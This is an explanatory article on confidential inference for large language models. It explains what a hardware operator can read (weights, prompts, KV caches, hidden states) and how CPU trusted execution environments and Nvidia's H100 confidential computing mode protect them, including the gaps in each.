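# Keeping model weights and prompts in memory hidden from the operator of the hardware

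## What the operator of rented hardware can read

Confidential inference means running an AI model on someone else's computers without letting whoever controls them read the model or the text users send it. A large language model consists of *weights* (or parameters), the numbers set by training, and an *architecture*, the order in which a program multiplies and adds them. Running one at a useful speed takes accelerators, specialised chips that are mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Machines with these chips are expensive, so many developers rent them from a cloud company. The operator of a rented machine is the cloud or data-centre company, its staff, or an intruder who has gained the same access. Without special measures, the operator can read whatever the machine is working on.

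*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, describes three parties that share the machine. The *model owner* trained or adapted the model and wants to hide its weights and architecture from the other two. The *data owner*, usually the end user, wants to hide prompts and replies from the other two. The *service provider* supplies the hardware, either as bare infrastructure on which the model owner builds a service or as a finished service such as Amazon Bedrock. It has no secrets of its own in the computation, but wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see theirs.

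Some deployments need to hide only the prompts or only the weights from the operator. A company that runs an open model such as Kimi K3 on a rented server has only its prompts to hide, because anyone can download the weights. When a hospital runs a developer's closed model on its own servers, the hospital is both the operator and the owner of the data, so only the weights need to be hidden.

A data owner may also distrust the model owner, which is a separate problem. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia limits Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton bars employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Customers had objected to a June policy change that lets Anthropic keep usage logs of its Fable model for 30 days. Shutting out the hardware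 operator does little for such customers unless they can also check what the model owner's program does with their text.

### The path of one request

Suppose that a model owner rents a server, takes no special measures, and a lawyer sends the model a contract of 10,000 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, about four characters of English on average.)

Model weights start as a file on a disk or in cloud storage. The server's processor reads the file into its own memory, decrypting it if the disk is encrypted, and copies it to the accelerators. The weights then stay unencrypted in accelerator memory, where the operator can read them. The operator can also intercept them on the way there.

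The contract travels over an encrypted network connection, like the one between a browser and a bank. In the simplest arrangement, that connection ends at one of the service provider's programs, which decrypts the text and forwards it. The server's processor then holds the contract unencrypted. It splits the text into tokens and sends their numbers to the accelerators, where the model's layers process them in turn and produce a reply one token at a time. The reply returns to the processor as numbers, is converted to text in ordinary memory, and is encrypted again only when it leaves for the lawyer's computer.

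The operator can therefore read the contract in the provider's front-end program, in processor memory, on the link between processor and accelerator, and in the accelerator's own memory. This takes no unusual skill. An administrator can read processor memory through the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Accelerators also have debugging features, such as memory dumps, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic single out as a way around any protection the processor has.

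### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Disk encryption has long protected data *at rest*, and encrypted connections have long protected data *in transit*. But if the provider's own key service holds the disk key, the provider can decrypt the disk. Data *in use* is harder to protect. An ordinary chip cannot usefully multiply encrypted numbers, so the weights and the contract have to be unencrypted while the chip computes on them.

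Homomorphic encryption, a family of mathematical methods for computing on data without decrypting it, could in principle stop the operator from reading weights and prompts, but it is far too slow for large language models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead in time and size at up to 10,000 times, and cites work in which small image classifiers took minutes for a single inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also judged the methods too immature for inference at the scale of large language models. The methods also give no protection against an operator who tampers with the computation.

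The remaining option is to keep the data in plaintext and isolate the place that holds it. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a machine whose code and data the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. An *enclave* is one protected program or area of memory inside a TEE. Debugging tools do not work inside it, and processors typically encrypt its contents before sending them off the chip to memory. *Attestation* is a statement of what code and settings the TEE is running, signed with a key in the hardware. A remote party can check this statement before sending the TEE anything secret.

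A threat model is the set of things that a designer assumes an attacker can do. In the one that Pattern Labs and Anthropic use, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE: the host machine and its operating system, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The assumption is the same whether this control comes from owning the building, from a disloyal employee or from a break-in. Each party also treats the other two as attackers.

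The designer promises that data inside the TEE stays secret from such an attacker and that nobody outside can alter the code there. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definitions the guide adopts, aims only to make reading a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack", so an attacker with enough money could still succeed. The promise doesn't cover keeping the service running, since an operator can still switch the machine off. It also protects the weights only while the model runs, so they could still leak from a careless backup elsewhere.

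### What lies in memory, and for how long

The weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, so the operator has plenty of time to try to read them. A leak harms the model owner and can't be undone, because the stolen copy works without the owner's help. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that training and fine-tuning alone cost tens of millions of dollars. If the model has dangerous capabilities, the harm extends well beyond its owner. For such models, a 2024 RAND report on securing weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, strongly recommends confidential computing at the top two of its five security levels. The architecture is stored alongside the weights for just as long. It takes up almost no space (a settings file and some code), but competitors could learn from a leak how the owner built the model.

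Data owners want to protect their prompts and outputs. Chrapek and colleagues give the example of health records that a cloud model processes for an insurer. A thief could misuse the records directly, or train another model on them from which strangers could later extract names and medical histories. The unencrypted text only needs to stay in memory until the reply is sent, but chat histories and usage logs often keep it much longer.

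As a model turns a prompt into output, it computes *hidden states*, which users never see. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token between two layers of the model. Each layer takes in the hidden states from the layer below and produces new ones. The program can then reuse the memory that held the old ones, so most hidden states last a fraction of a second. A leak threatens the data owner because hidden states derive from the prompt. It also threatens the model owner because they depend on the weights, so someone who records a layer's inputs and outputs has evidence about that layer.

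The *KV cache* lasts longer. To produce a new token, a model's attention layers compare it with all the earlier tokens, using two sets of numbers computed from each earlier token, its key and its value. The program stores these in the cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. It must keep the cache at least until the reply is complete. Providers have a strong reason to keep it longer, because the next request in a conversation usually begins with all the previous messages, and a stored cache saves processing them again.

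*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own service, which keeps the main part of the cache on solid-state disks for at least 72 hours. Information from a user's prompt therefore stays on disk for days after the answer arrives. A smaller part of the cache, covering only the most recent tokens, stays in the host machine's memory for minutes. Because the cache leaves the accelerator, a TEE around the accelerator covers it only if the system encrypts it on the way out.

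### How large each item is

The weights are by far the largest item. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill 1 TB, which is a realistic size. The larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3*, the model card of the open model mentioned above, lists 2.8 trillion, which take at least 1.4 TB at four bits each. The size depends on precision as much as on the number of parameters. In *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for inference, the 671 billion parameters of the older DeepSeek-V3 take over 1.34 TB at two bytes each, and half that at one. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 GB of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen of them, and hidden states have to travel between the chips.

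The lawyer's contract, at four characters per token and one byte per character, is 40 KB. The weights are 25 million times larger.

The KV cache falls in between, and its size follows from the model's configuration. For standard attention, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the formula

size in bytes = 2 × L × h × d × p × n

where L is the number of layers, h the number of attention heads in each layer, d the length of each head's key or value, p the bytes per number and n the number of tokens. The 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. Most recent models store less than this. Some let several heads share one key and value. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into a single list of 512 numbers per layer, with 64 more for the token's position, and the factors 2 and h drop out. *KV-LTM* (2026),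 a study of caches as long-term memory for assistants, works the sum for that configuration:

61 layers × (512 + 64) numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

For the contract's 10,000 tokens, that comes to about 0.7 GB, more than 17,000 times the size of the text. The size varies widely between models.

| Model | KV cache per token | For 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 5.2 GB |
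| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327 KB | 3.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 0.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 8.9 MB |

The per-token figures for the first three models come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The figure for the last model comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and excludes the small part of the cache that covers only the latest tokens. For a long conversation of 128,000 tokens, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache for Llama-3.1 405B at 66 GB, which is most of the memory of an H100.

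### Why protecting only a part is tempting

Encryption and decryption take time, and the work grows with the amount of data protected. *Selective protection* schemes reduce that work by shielding only the memory, layers or values that someone has judged sensitive and leaving the rest exposed. A data owner who cares only about the 40 KB of text and 0.7 GB of cache described above could leave the terabyte of weights, which may be public, unprotected. A model owner could similarly hide only a few well-chosen layers, if that would make the rest useless to a thief.

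The bargain is less good than the ratio suggests. For one thing, the ratio describes a single request, and a busy server handles many at once. About 950 prompts of the contract's length would fill as much memory with KV cache as DeepSeek-V3's weights do at one byte each, and according to *FengHuang*, large serving systems such as SGLang do reserve most of their accelerator memory for the cache. (Stronger compression helps here. At 890 bytes per token, the same 950 prompts would need under 9 GB.)

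The more serious difficulty is that every layer of the model has to process the prompt, which produces far more data to hide. In Kimi K3 a hidden state has 7,168 numbers, so at two bytes per number the 10,000 tokens of the contract take up 143 MB between one layer and the next. Over the model's 93 layers, 40 KB of text becomes about 13 GB of hidden states, and the accelerator computes them in the same place where it uses the weights. A scheme that protects the prompt but leaves the weights exposed has to keep all 13 GB hidden from the operator, or show that the operator can learn little from the visible part. If the scheme hides only a few layers, the operator can read their inputs and outputs.

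## How a server processor keeps its operator out of memory

An operator can read a server's memory in two ways. An administrator can run software that reads memory through the processor. Someone with physical access can attach a probe to the wires between the processor and its memory chips, or remove the chips and read them elsewhere. Processors use *access control* to stop the administrator's software. The hardware checks the source of each memory request and blocks unauthorized ones. Processors protect against physical attacks with *memory encryption*, which scrambles data before it leaves the processor.

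A server needs both access checks and memory encryption. Access checks can't stop a physical probe, because it reads memory without going through them. Encryption protects data only outside the processor chip. Data in the processor's caches, the small fast memories next to its cores, is plaintext, and the operator's software runs on the same chip, so access checks have to keep that software from reading it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect single programs by running them in enclaves. SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key, so only the access checks keep one enclave from reading another (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*).

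### Two ways to encrypt a line of memory

Processors move data to and from memory in *cache lines* of 64 bytes. The usual cipher for encrypting them is AES, which uses a secret key to turn each 16-byte block into another 16-byte block, so each line takes four blocks. Software cannot read the key.

With *direct encryption*, the data itself goes through the cipher. AMD (2022) describes the variant in its server chips. On a write, the memory controller takes an outgoing block P, combines it with a value T that depends on the address, encrypts the result under the key K, and combines it with T again:

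C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The controller sends only the ciphertext C to memory. On a read, it fetches C and, once C arrives, runs the steps in reverse. Because T depends on the address, identical data at two addresses looks different in memory.

*Counter-mode encryption* never puts the data through the cipher. Each line has a counter, which goes up by one at every write. The controller feeds the address and the counter into the cipher and gets a string of random-looking bits, the *one-time pad*, which it XORs with the data:

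C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, counter)

On a read, the controller computes the same pad and XORs it with the ciphertext, which restores P. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is faster if the counter is already in a cache on the chip, because the controller can compute the pad while the data is still on its way, leaving only the XOR. The counters can be stored in memory unencrypted, because nobody can compute a pad without the key.

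Suppose a program writes the 4-bit value 1011 to the same address twice. Direct encryption might store it as 0110 both times. Counter mode XORs the value with a different pad for each write. If the pads are 1100 and 0101, it stores 0111 the first time and 1110 the second.

| | Direct encryption | Counter mode |
|---|---|---|
| First write of 1011 | 0110 | 1011 ⊕ 1100 = 0111 |
| Second write of 1011 | 0110 | 1011 ⊕ 0101 = 1110 |

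Under direct encryption, someone watching the wires sees 0110 twice and learns that the value is the same. In counter mode, they see 0111 and then 1110, and learn only that a write took place.

Counter mode depends on never using a pad twice. If the controller reused the pad 1100 for a different value, say 0010, the ciphertext would be 1110. XORing it with the earlier ciphertext 0111 gives 1001, which is also the XOR of the two secret values, because the pad cancels out.

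Intel (2026), in a technical paper on memory protection, calls its direct encryption a codebook because, for a given key and address, the same plaintext always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who keeps watching can therefore build a dictionary for each 16-byte block. In AMD's example, an attacker who knows that a virtual machine stores a 0 at a certain moment can note the ciphertext and recognise the 0 whenever it is stored at the same address again. Someone who sees the memory only once, for instance by removing the chips from a machine that has lost power, cannot build such a dictionary. AMD advises programmers to store a random number or a counter next to a short secret, so that the block changes at every write. This takes up extra memory, and programmers have to add the variation that counter mode provides automatically.

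Host software can also collect ciphertext if the processor lets it read protected memory. On Intel's chips with protected virtual machines, each cache line has a bit that marks it as private, and the host gets a fixed pattern when it tries to read such a line. AMD's chips originally let the host read the ciphertext. AMD's *SNPeek*, a bulletin replying to researchers who had drawn information from what the host could observe, points to a feature called Ciphertext Hiding in the newer Zen 5 processors. With the feature on, the host reads only a constant byte, according to Kalra's *Add SEV-SNP CipherTextHiding feature support*, a Linux kernel change that lets the machine's administrator enable it. Neither measure affects a probe on the wires.

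### Integrity and freshness

An attacker who cannot read memory may still change it. AMD (2020) therefore requires that under its SEV-SNP technology, a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. This requirement covers both *integrity* (nobody has altered the data) and *freshness* (nobody has put back an older version).

Counter mode makes precise alterations easy. In the toy example, an attacker who flips the last bit of the stored 1110 makes it 1111, which decrypts to 1010, changing exactly one bit of the secret value. Under direct encryption, the same flip would garble the whole block. *Counter-light Memory Encryption* (Wang, Kotra and colleagues, 2024) notes that counter mode therefore needs longer *message authentication codes* (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that the processor computes from the data with a secret key and stores beside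 it. When the processor reads the line back, it recomputes the tag and compares the two.

Tags do not guarantee that a line is current. An attacker can record a line along with its tag and its counter, wait for the program to overwrite them, and put all three back, and they will still match. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes an attack in which the attacker loads a forged enclave, records part of it, and later copies that part over part of a genuine enclave. The processor would then run the forged code while attesting that it was running the genuine program.

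The counters must be kept out of the attacker's reach, but the processor has too little storage for all of them. The original SGX engine, which Gueron designed for Intel's 2015 generation of processors, therefore arranged them in a tree. Eight 56-bit counters fit into one cache line, together with a 56-bit tag. The tag depends on another counter one level up, which shares a line with seven others, and so on to a top level that stays on the chip. To replay an old value, the attacker would have to replay the matching counters at every level, but cannot change the top one. If any tag fails to match, the engine locks the memory controller and the machine has to restart with new keys. By Gueron's estimate, guessing a valid tag would take about two million years on one machine.

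The tree takes up a lot of memory. SGX set aside 128 MB by default, of which programs could use 96 MB. Tags and the lowest counters took 24 MB, the higher levels took less than 2 MB, and most of the rest went to gaps that simplify addressing. The top level was stored on the chip and took 4 KB.

It also adds traffic, because the engine may have to fetch six lines from memory to read and check one. A small cache for counters cuts this to two at best. In Gueron's test, a Go-playing program that fit entirely in the protected region ran 2.2% to 14% slower, with an average of 5.5%.

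### Why large memories lost their counters

SGX started on desktop computers, where programs used it to protect a password store or a fingerprint check. Cloud customers then began to put whole applications inside enclaves, and 96 MB of protected memory was far too little for them. A terabyte of model weights is about 10,000 times that size.

Johnson and colleagues, who worked on SGX at Intel, considered enlarging the tree by adding storage on the chip or adding levels. Protected memory grows in proportion to the storage on the chip, whereas each added level multiplies it by eight. To protect a terabyte, either the 4 KB on the chip would have to grow to about 40 MB, or the tree would need five more levels, and an uncached read could then require fetching eleven lines instead of six. Either way, tags and the lowest counters would occupy another 250 GB. Later designs pack counters more tightly,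 and Wang and colleagues put the counters' storage at 1.6% to 3.2% of memory. But programs that jump around in memory still cause extra traffic, because the processor has to fetch many counters.

Intel therefore removed the tree and the counters. According to an Intel support page, this change raised the limit on SGX memory from 256 MB to as much as 512 GB per processor, starting with the third generation of Xeon Scalable server chips. The current Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ chips use the same method, a form of direct encryption called AES-XTS. Intel's protected virtual machines use it too, and AMD's server chips also encrypt without counters. Wang and colleagues describe such encryption as widespread in the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

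Without the tree, Intel needed another way to stop software from reaching protected memory under a false address. A server's memory layout is complicated, and an attacker who can change its settings might make two addresses lead to the same place, one of them outside the range that SGX protects. The old engine would have detected any resulting change. Now the processor marks each protected line with one bit, stored in the spare space that server memory has for correcting errors. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit cannot reveal when two addresses inside the protected range lead to the same place, so trusted firmware checks for this when the machine starts.

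These checks don't help against someone with a probe. Intel offers tags as an option on some chips, 28 bits per line, and stores them in the error-correction space as well. That costs no extra traffic but leaves less room for correcting errors, and an old line with its old tag still passes. Intel's published comparisons amount to this:

| Attack | Original SGX | Current, without tags | Current, with tags |
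|---|---|---|---|
| Host software reads, alters or replays memory | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Physical attacker reads memory | Stopped | Stopped only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | Stopped only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once |
| Physical attacker alters memory | Stopped | Not stopped | Partly stopped |
| Physical attacker replays old memory | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

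AMD likewise excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine from SEV-SNP's guarantees, reasoning that they are very complex and need considerable local access and resources. That assumption is reasonable for a remote intruder but much weaker when the attacker owns the building, and the gap matters most for dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's top two security levels for model weights call for a trusted execution environment (TEE) that protects against physical attacks, which current server processors do only in part.

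Intel kept counters only for the external link between the chips in a two-processor server. It encrypts data on that link in counter mode and checks the data's integrity and freshness.

Direct encryption also slows memory reads, since decryption can only begin once the data has arrived. On an Intel server processor, Wang and colleagues measured an extra 10 nanoseconds per access, and programs with irregular access patterns ran 9% slower on average. When a program reads memory in a predictable order, the processor can fetch data ahead of time and hide most of the delay.

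### A process or a whole virtual machine

SGX protects one process, a single running program. The operating system and the hypervisor are outside the enclave, so a customer has to trust only the processor and the code inside it. But programs constantly rely on the operating system for tasks such as opening files, and these requests leave the enclave. At first, developers had to split their program by hand into a protected and an unprotected part. Most now put a *library operating system* such as Gramine inside the enclave, a thin layer that intercepts the requests and handles some of them itself. Gramine does not support every request equally well, which caused slowdowns when Chrapek and colleagues set up language models in SGX.

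Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Ordinary AI software runs there largely unchanged, but the customer has to trust all the software in the virtual machine. If an intruder gets in through a flaw in a network service running there, memory encryption doesn't help, because the processor decrypts memory for any code that runs inside the virtual machine.

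| | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of protection | One process | A virtual machine | A virtual machine |
| Protected memory | Up to 512 GB per processor, 1 TB with two | Up to terabytes | Up to terabytes |
| Software to trust | The program and usually a small library operating system | The program, a full operating system and its services, Intel's TDX module | The program, a full operating system and its services, AMD's firmware |

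The figures for virtual machines come from *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026). Chen, Zeng and colleagues, who wrote it, consider virtual-machine TEEs the more practical choice for large models. Kimi K3 supports their view, since its weights take up at least 1.4 TB, more than SGX can protect on a two-processor server.

TDX and SEV-SNP give each virtual machine its own encryption key, but they enforce access differently. With TDX, Intel's chips put the key's number in the upper bits of the memory address. Only the TDX module, trusted software that runs in a special processor mode, can use the numbers reserved for protected virtual machines. If the host overwrites a private line of memory, the processor allows the write but clears the line's private bit, and the virtual machine gets an error the next time it reads the line.

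AMD's chips block the write itself. A table records whether each 4 KB page of memory belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or AMD's security processor, and only the owner may write to the page. The table also records the address the virtual machine uses for the page, so the hypervisor cannot make two of the virtual machine's pages share the same memory. The virtual machine has to accept each page the hypervisor assigns before using it, because otherwise the hypervisor could swap one page for another unnoticed. The chip also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over from the virtual machine, so the hypervisor cannot read the data the program was just working on.

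### Why some pages stay shared

A virtual machine must share some of its memory pages to communicate with anything outside it. Network cards and disks exchange data by reading and writing memory directly. The operator controls these devices, so letting a network card read private pages would also expose them to the operator. AMD's design treats every such device as malicious, along with the hypervisor and the host's drivers.

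TDX and SEV-SNP distinguish *private* pages, which only the virtual machine can use, from *shared* pages, which the hypervisor and devices can also read and write. Most pages are normally private. The virtual machine chooses whether a page is private or shared by setting one bit in its page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical ones. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page, giving the virtual machine this choice helps prevent it from accidentally putting sensitive data in shared memory.

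Suppose the encrypted connection carrying the lawyer's contract ends inside the virtual machine. The network card writes the incoming packets to shared pages. The virtual machine copies them to private pages and decrypts them there, where the 40 KB of text fills ten pages. It encrypts the reply in private memory and copies the result to a shared page for the card to send. The operator can read the shared pages at any time but finds only ciphertext. The processor's memory encryption does not provide this protection, so AMD tells customers to use encrypted connections for the network and full-disk encryption for storage.

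The hypervisor can also change a shared page at any time. According to a fuller copy of the Linux page in the source code of the OpenBMC firmware project, kernel developers should treat shared memory like memory that any untrusted program can write to.

An accelerator is also a device, so weights and prompts have to pass through shared memory pages to reach it unless the processor can admit it to the protected boundary.

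## How an accelerator is brought inside the protected boundary

A designer can protect a model that runs on an accelerator either by using a processor's TEE to control an ordinary accelerator or by building a TEE into the accelerator itself.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) mentions three versions of the first approach that researchers have tried. SAGE uses an SGX enclave to check what is running on a GPU, and Honeycomb analyses GPU programs when they load. HIX changes the connection between the processor and the GPU, but does not protect against someone who taps that connection or the GPU's memory with a probe.

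This approach leaves the weights unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, which the host's administrator can read over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. A processor's TEE could encrypt the weights before sending them, but an ordinary GPU has no hardware-protected place to keep the key or the decrypted weights. Designs that use ordinary accelerators therefore have to withhold the secret data from them or disguise it.

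A chipmaker can solve the problem in hardware. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU with its own TEE. It still depends on a TEE in the CPU, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The application and Nvidia's driver run there in a protected virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. The driver then extends the protected boundary to the GPU.

### Starting the GPU

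The operator has physical access to the GPU and can try to install altered firmware on it. Nvidia uses *secure boot* to prevent this. The GPU contains several small controllers that start one after another, and each checks Nvidia's signature on the next one's firmware before letting it run.

Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together the startup sequence from Nvidia's forum posts, patents and driver code. On some boards, a separate security chip starts first. The *Foundation Security Processor* starts next and checks the *GPU System Processor* (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The GSP then checks *SEC2*, a controller designed for confidential computing. The GSP's firmware ships with the driver, so Nvidia can update it without changing the chip.

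Firmware with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because an operator could install an old version that Nvidia signed before anyone found a flaw in it. The operator could also change the GPU's security settings. The GPU therefore produces a signed attestation report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. A program in the virtual machine compares these with Nvidia's reference values before any work starts.

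An operator could also take a GPU away from one customer and search its memory for leftover data. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that switching confidential mode on or off requires a reset. During the reset, the GPU blocks all access to its memory until its firmware has erased the contents. The reset also destroys the session keys.

The driver and the GSP create those keys when the virtual machine starts. They use SPDM, an industry protocol with which devices prove their identity and agree on keys. It includes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read. From this one secret, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys:

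- Six protect the driver's communication with the GSP: two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers and two for error reports.
- Six protect commands and data sent to SEC2.
- 32 belong to the *copy engines*, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. An H100 has eight of them for this purpose, and each has one key per direction for applications and another per direction for the driver.

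### The protected region

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside part of its memory as a *protected region* that the host cannot read. Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example of the region's share, which would be 72 of the 80 GB on an H100. The host can still read the rest.

The H100's memory protection is based on an earlier method for protecting video. Nvidia's graphics chips already had a region of memory for decoded video frames, and any unit that read from it, except the display hardware, got an error if it tried to write elsewhere. The H100 applies a similar rule to its compute units. Once a unit has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside, so a faulty program cannot copy weights to where the operator could read them. Data leaves the region only through units that encrypt it, chiefly the copy engines.

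Inside the region, the weights are in plaintext, because Nvidia protects this memory with access control instead of encryption. The H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, and Nvidia's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the wires inside. CPU designers cannot exclude probing of the memory wires, because server memory comes in removable modules.

A processor normally accesses a PCIe device's memory and control registers through address ranges set by the device's *base address registers*. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU also blocks this access to the protected region of memory and hides most of the control registers.

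Gu and colleagues tested the second part by reading the whole 16 MB register window on two H100s, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the 4.2 million reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 returned something other than zero or an error. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later paper by the same team (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), describes this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers. That figure slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most of those addresses returned nothing useful with the mode off either. It is fairer to compare the roughly 333,000 addresses that returned a value before with the 1,042 that still do, which is a similar reduction. Nobody outside Nvidia knows what most of the 1,042 are for.

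Debugging features can also give the operator access to protected data. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confidential mode disables the debugging port engineers use to inspect a chip and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. It also turns off the GPU's performance counters, because their readings could reveal what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can start the GPU in a mode that turns them back on but keeps the encryption. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a customer would notice.

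### The path of one block of weights

Suppose that the model's weights have already reached the confidential virtual machine. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private pages, and the processor cannot write to the GPU's protected region. They exchange data through a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary shared memory that holds only encrypted data. A block of weights takes the following path:

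1. The block starts in private memory. The processor encrypts it on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it again when the driver reads it.
2. The driver encrypts the block a second time, in software, with a session key that the GPU also has. It also computes an authentication tag.
3. The driver writes the ciphertext and the tag to the bounce buffer. The operator can read and change them there.
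4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches both over PCIe.
5. The copy engine computes its own tag. If the two tags differ, decryption fails and the GPU reports an error.
6. Otherwise, the copy engine writes the decrypted block to the protected region, where the compute units can read it at full speed.

Results return through the same steps in reverse, encrypted with a different key. The second encryption slows the transfer, but the weights only have to be transferred once, when the model loads.

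The cipher is AES-GCM, a form of counter mode with a built-in tag. Each message uses a new *initialization vector*, a 96-bit number that serves the same purpose as the counter in memory encryption. The driver and the copy engine each track this number and increase it by one after every message. If the operator records a block and resends it, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the wrong number and the tag does not match. The bounce buffer is therefore protected against replay, unlike the memory of current server processors.

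A key becomes unusable once all its numbers have been used, and encrypting very large amounts of data with one key also makes the cipher easier to attack. Nvidia's software can replace keys while the GPU runs, but its August release notes (Nvidia, 2025) list as exceptions the newer Blackwell GPUs and servers that join eight Hopper GPUs. On those servers, customers have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

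### What outside researchers could reconstruct

Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver, the part that runs inside the operating system, but not the firmware on the GPU or the driver that applications use. Gu and colleagues modified the kernel driver to record what it sent to an H100. They also learned which keys the unpublished driver was using by intercepting its calls to OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library.

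They found six paths by which data crosses between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests and the GPU's replies | Message headers and memory addresses |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Blocks of up to 4 KB in the test | How long each transfer takes |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that manage memory shared by processor and GPU | Signed set-up commands, which contain no secrets |
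| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe memory that a program has freed | The signed commands and the signals that report completion |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a new report arrives |
| CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform | An application's programs and data | Unknown |

None of these gaps exposed weights or prompts, but the host can see information about the activity around them. The headers of GSP commands, for instance, include a length, from which the researchers could often infer what kind of command the driver had sent. They also timed 4,394 transfers and found that blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than blocks of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. The 2026 paper concludes that Nvidia's system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting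 the headers and either making transfer times uniform or adding random delays.

The host can alter the completion signals for memory erasure as well as read them. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so it cannot protect the signals it sends back. The researchers could not find out why Nvidia designed SEC2 this way. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team.

The CUDA path matters most for a language model because it carries the model's weights and the programs that use them. It is also the path that researchers could observe least. They saw the closed driver collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but did not see how it launches a program on the GPU, so their account of that step is an informed guess based on how the open parts of the system work. Nvidia's white papers do confirm that the copy engines decrypt incoming data.

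The researchers also don't know how the GSP checks SEC2's firmware or how Nvidia updates it. Nvidia's patents and a company presentation differ on which controller signs the attestation report. The count of 44 keys depends on the driver version, since older drivers had no separate keys for memory erasure.

A customer who relies on an H100 therefore has to trust Nvidia's closed firmware. Attestation can prove that the GPU is running exactly the firmware Nvidia released, but not that this firmware is free of mistakes.

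### Several accelerators in one TEE

When several Nvidia GPUs share a model, they pass hidden states to each other over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection. How well this connection is protected depends on the hardware generation.

On Nvidia's Hopper hardware, one confidential virtual machine can use either a single GPU or all eight in a server, together with the four switches that connect them. Nvidia calls the eight-GPU mode Protected PCIe. Hopper encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic among the GPUs.

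This is a retreat from Nvidia's earlier description. In 2023 Nertney listed both NVLink and PCIe as connections an attacker might tap, and wrote that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise the data on NVLink, and calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The reply adds that an attacker would need hard-to-get equipment, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice.

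Those obstacles would deter a dishonest technician more than a well-funded attacker who owns the building. Host software is a smaller worry because the GPUs and switches all belong to the same virtual machine, and Nvidia's attestation for this mode covers both.

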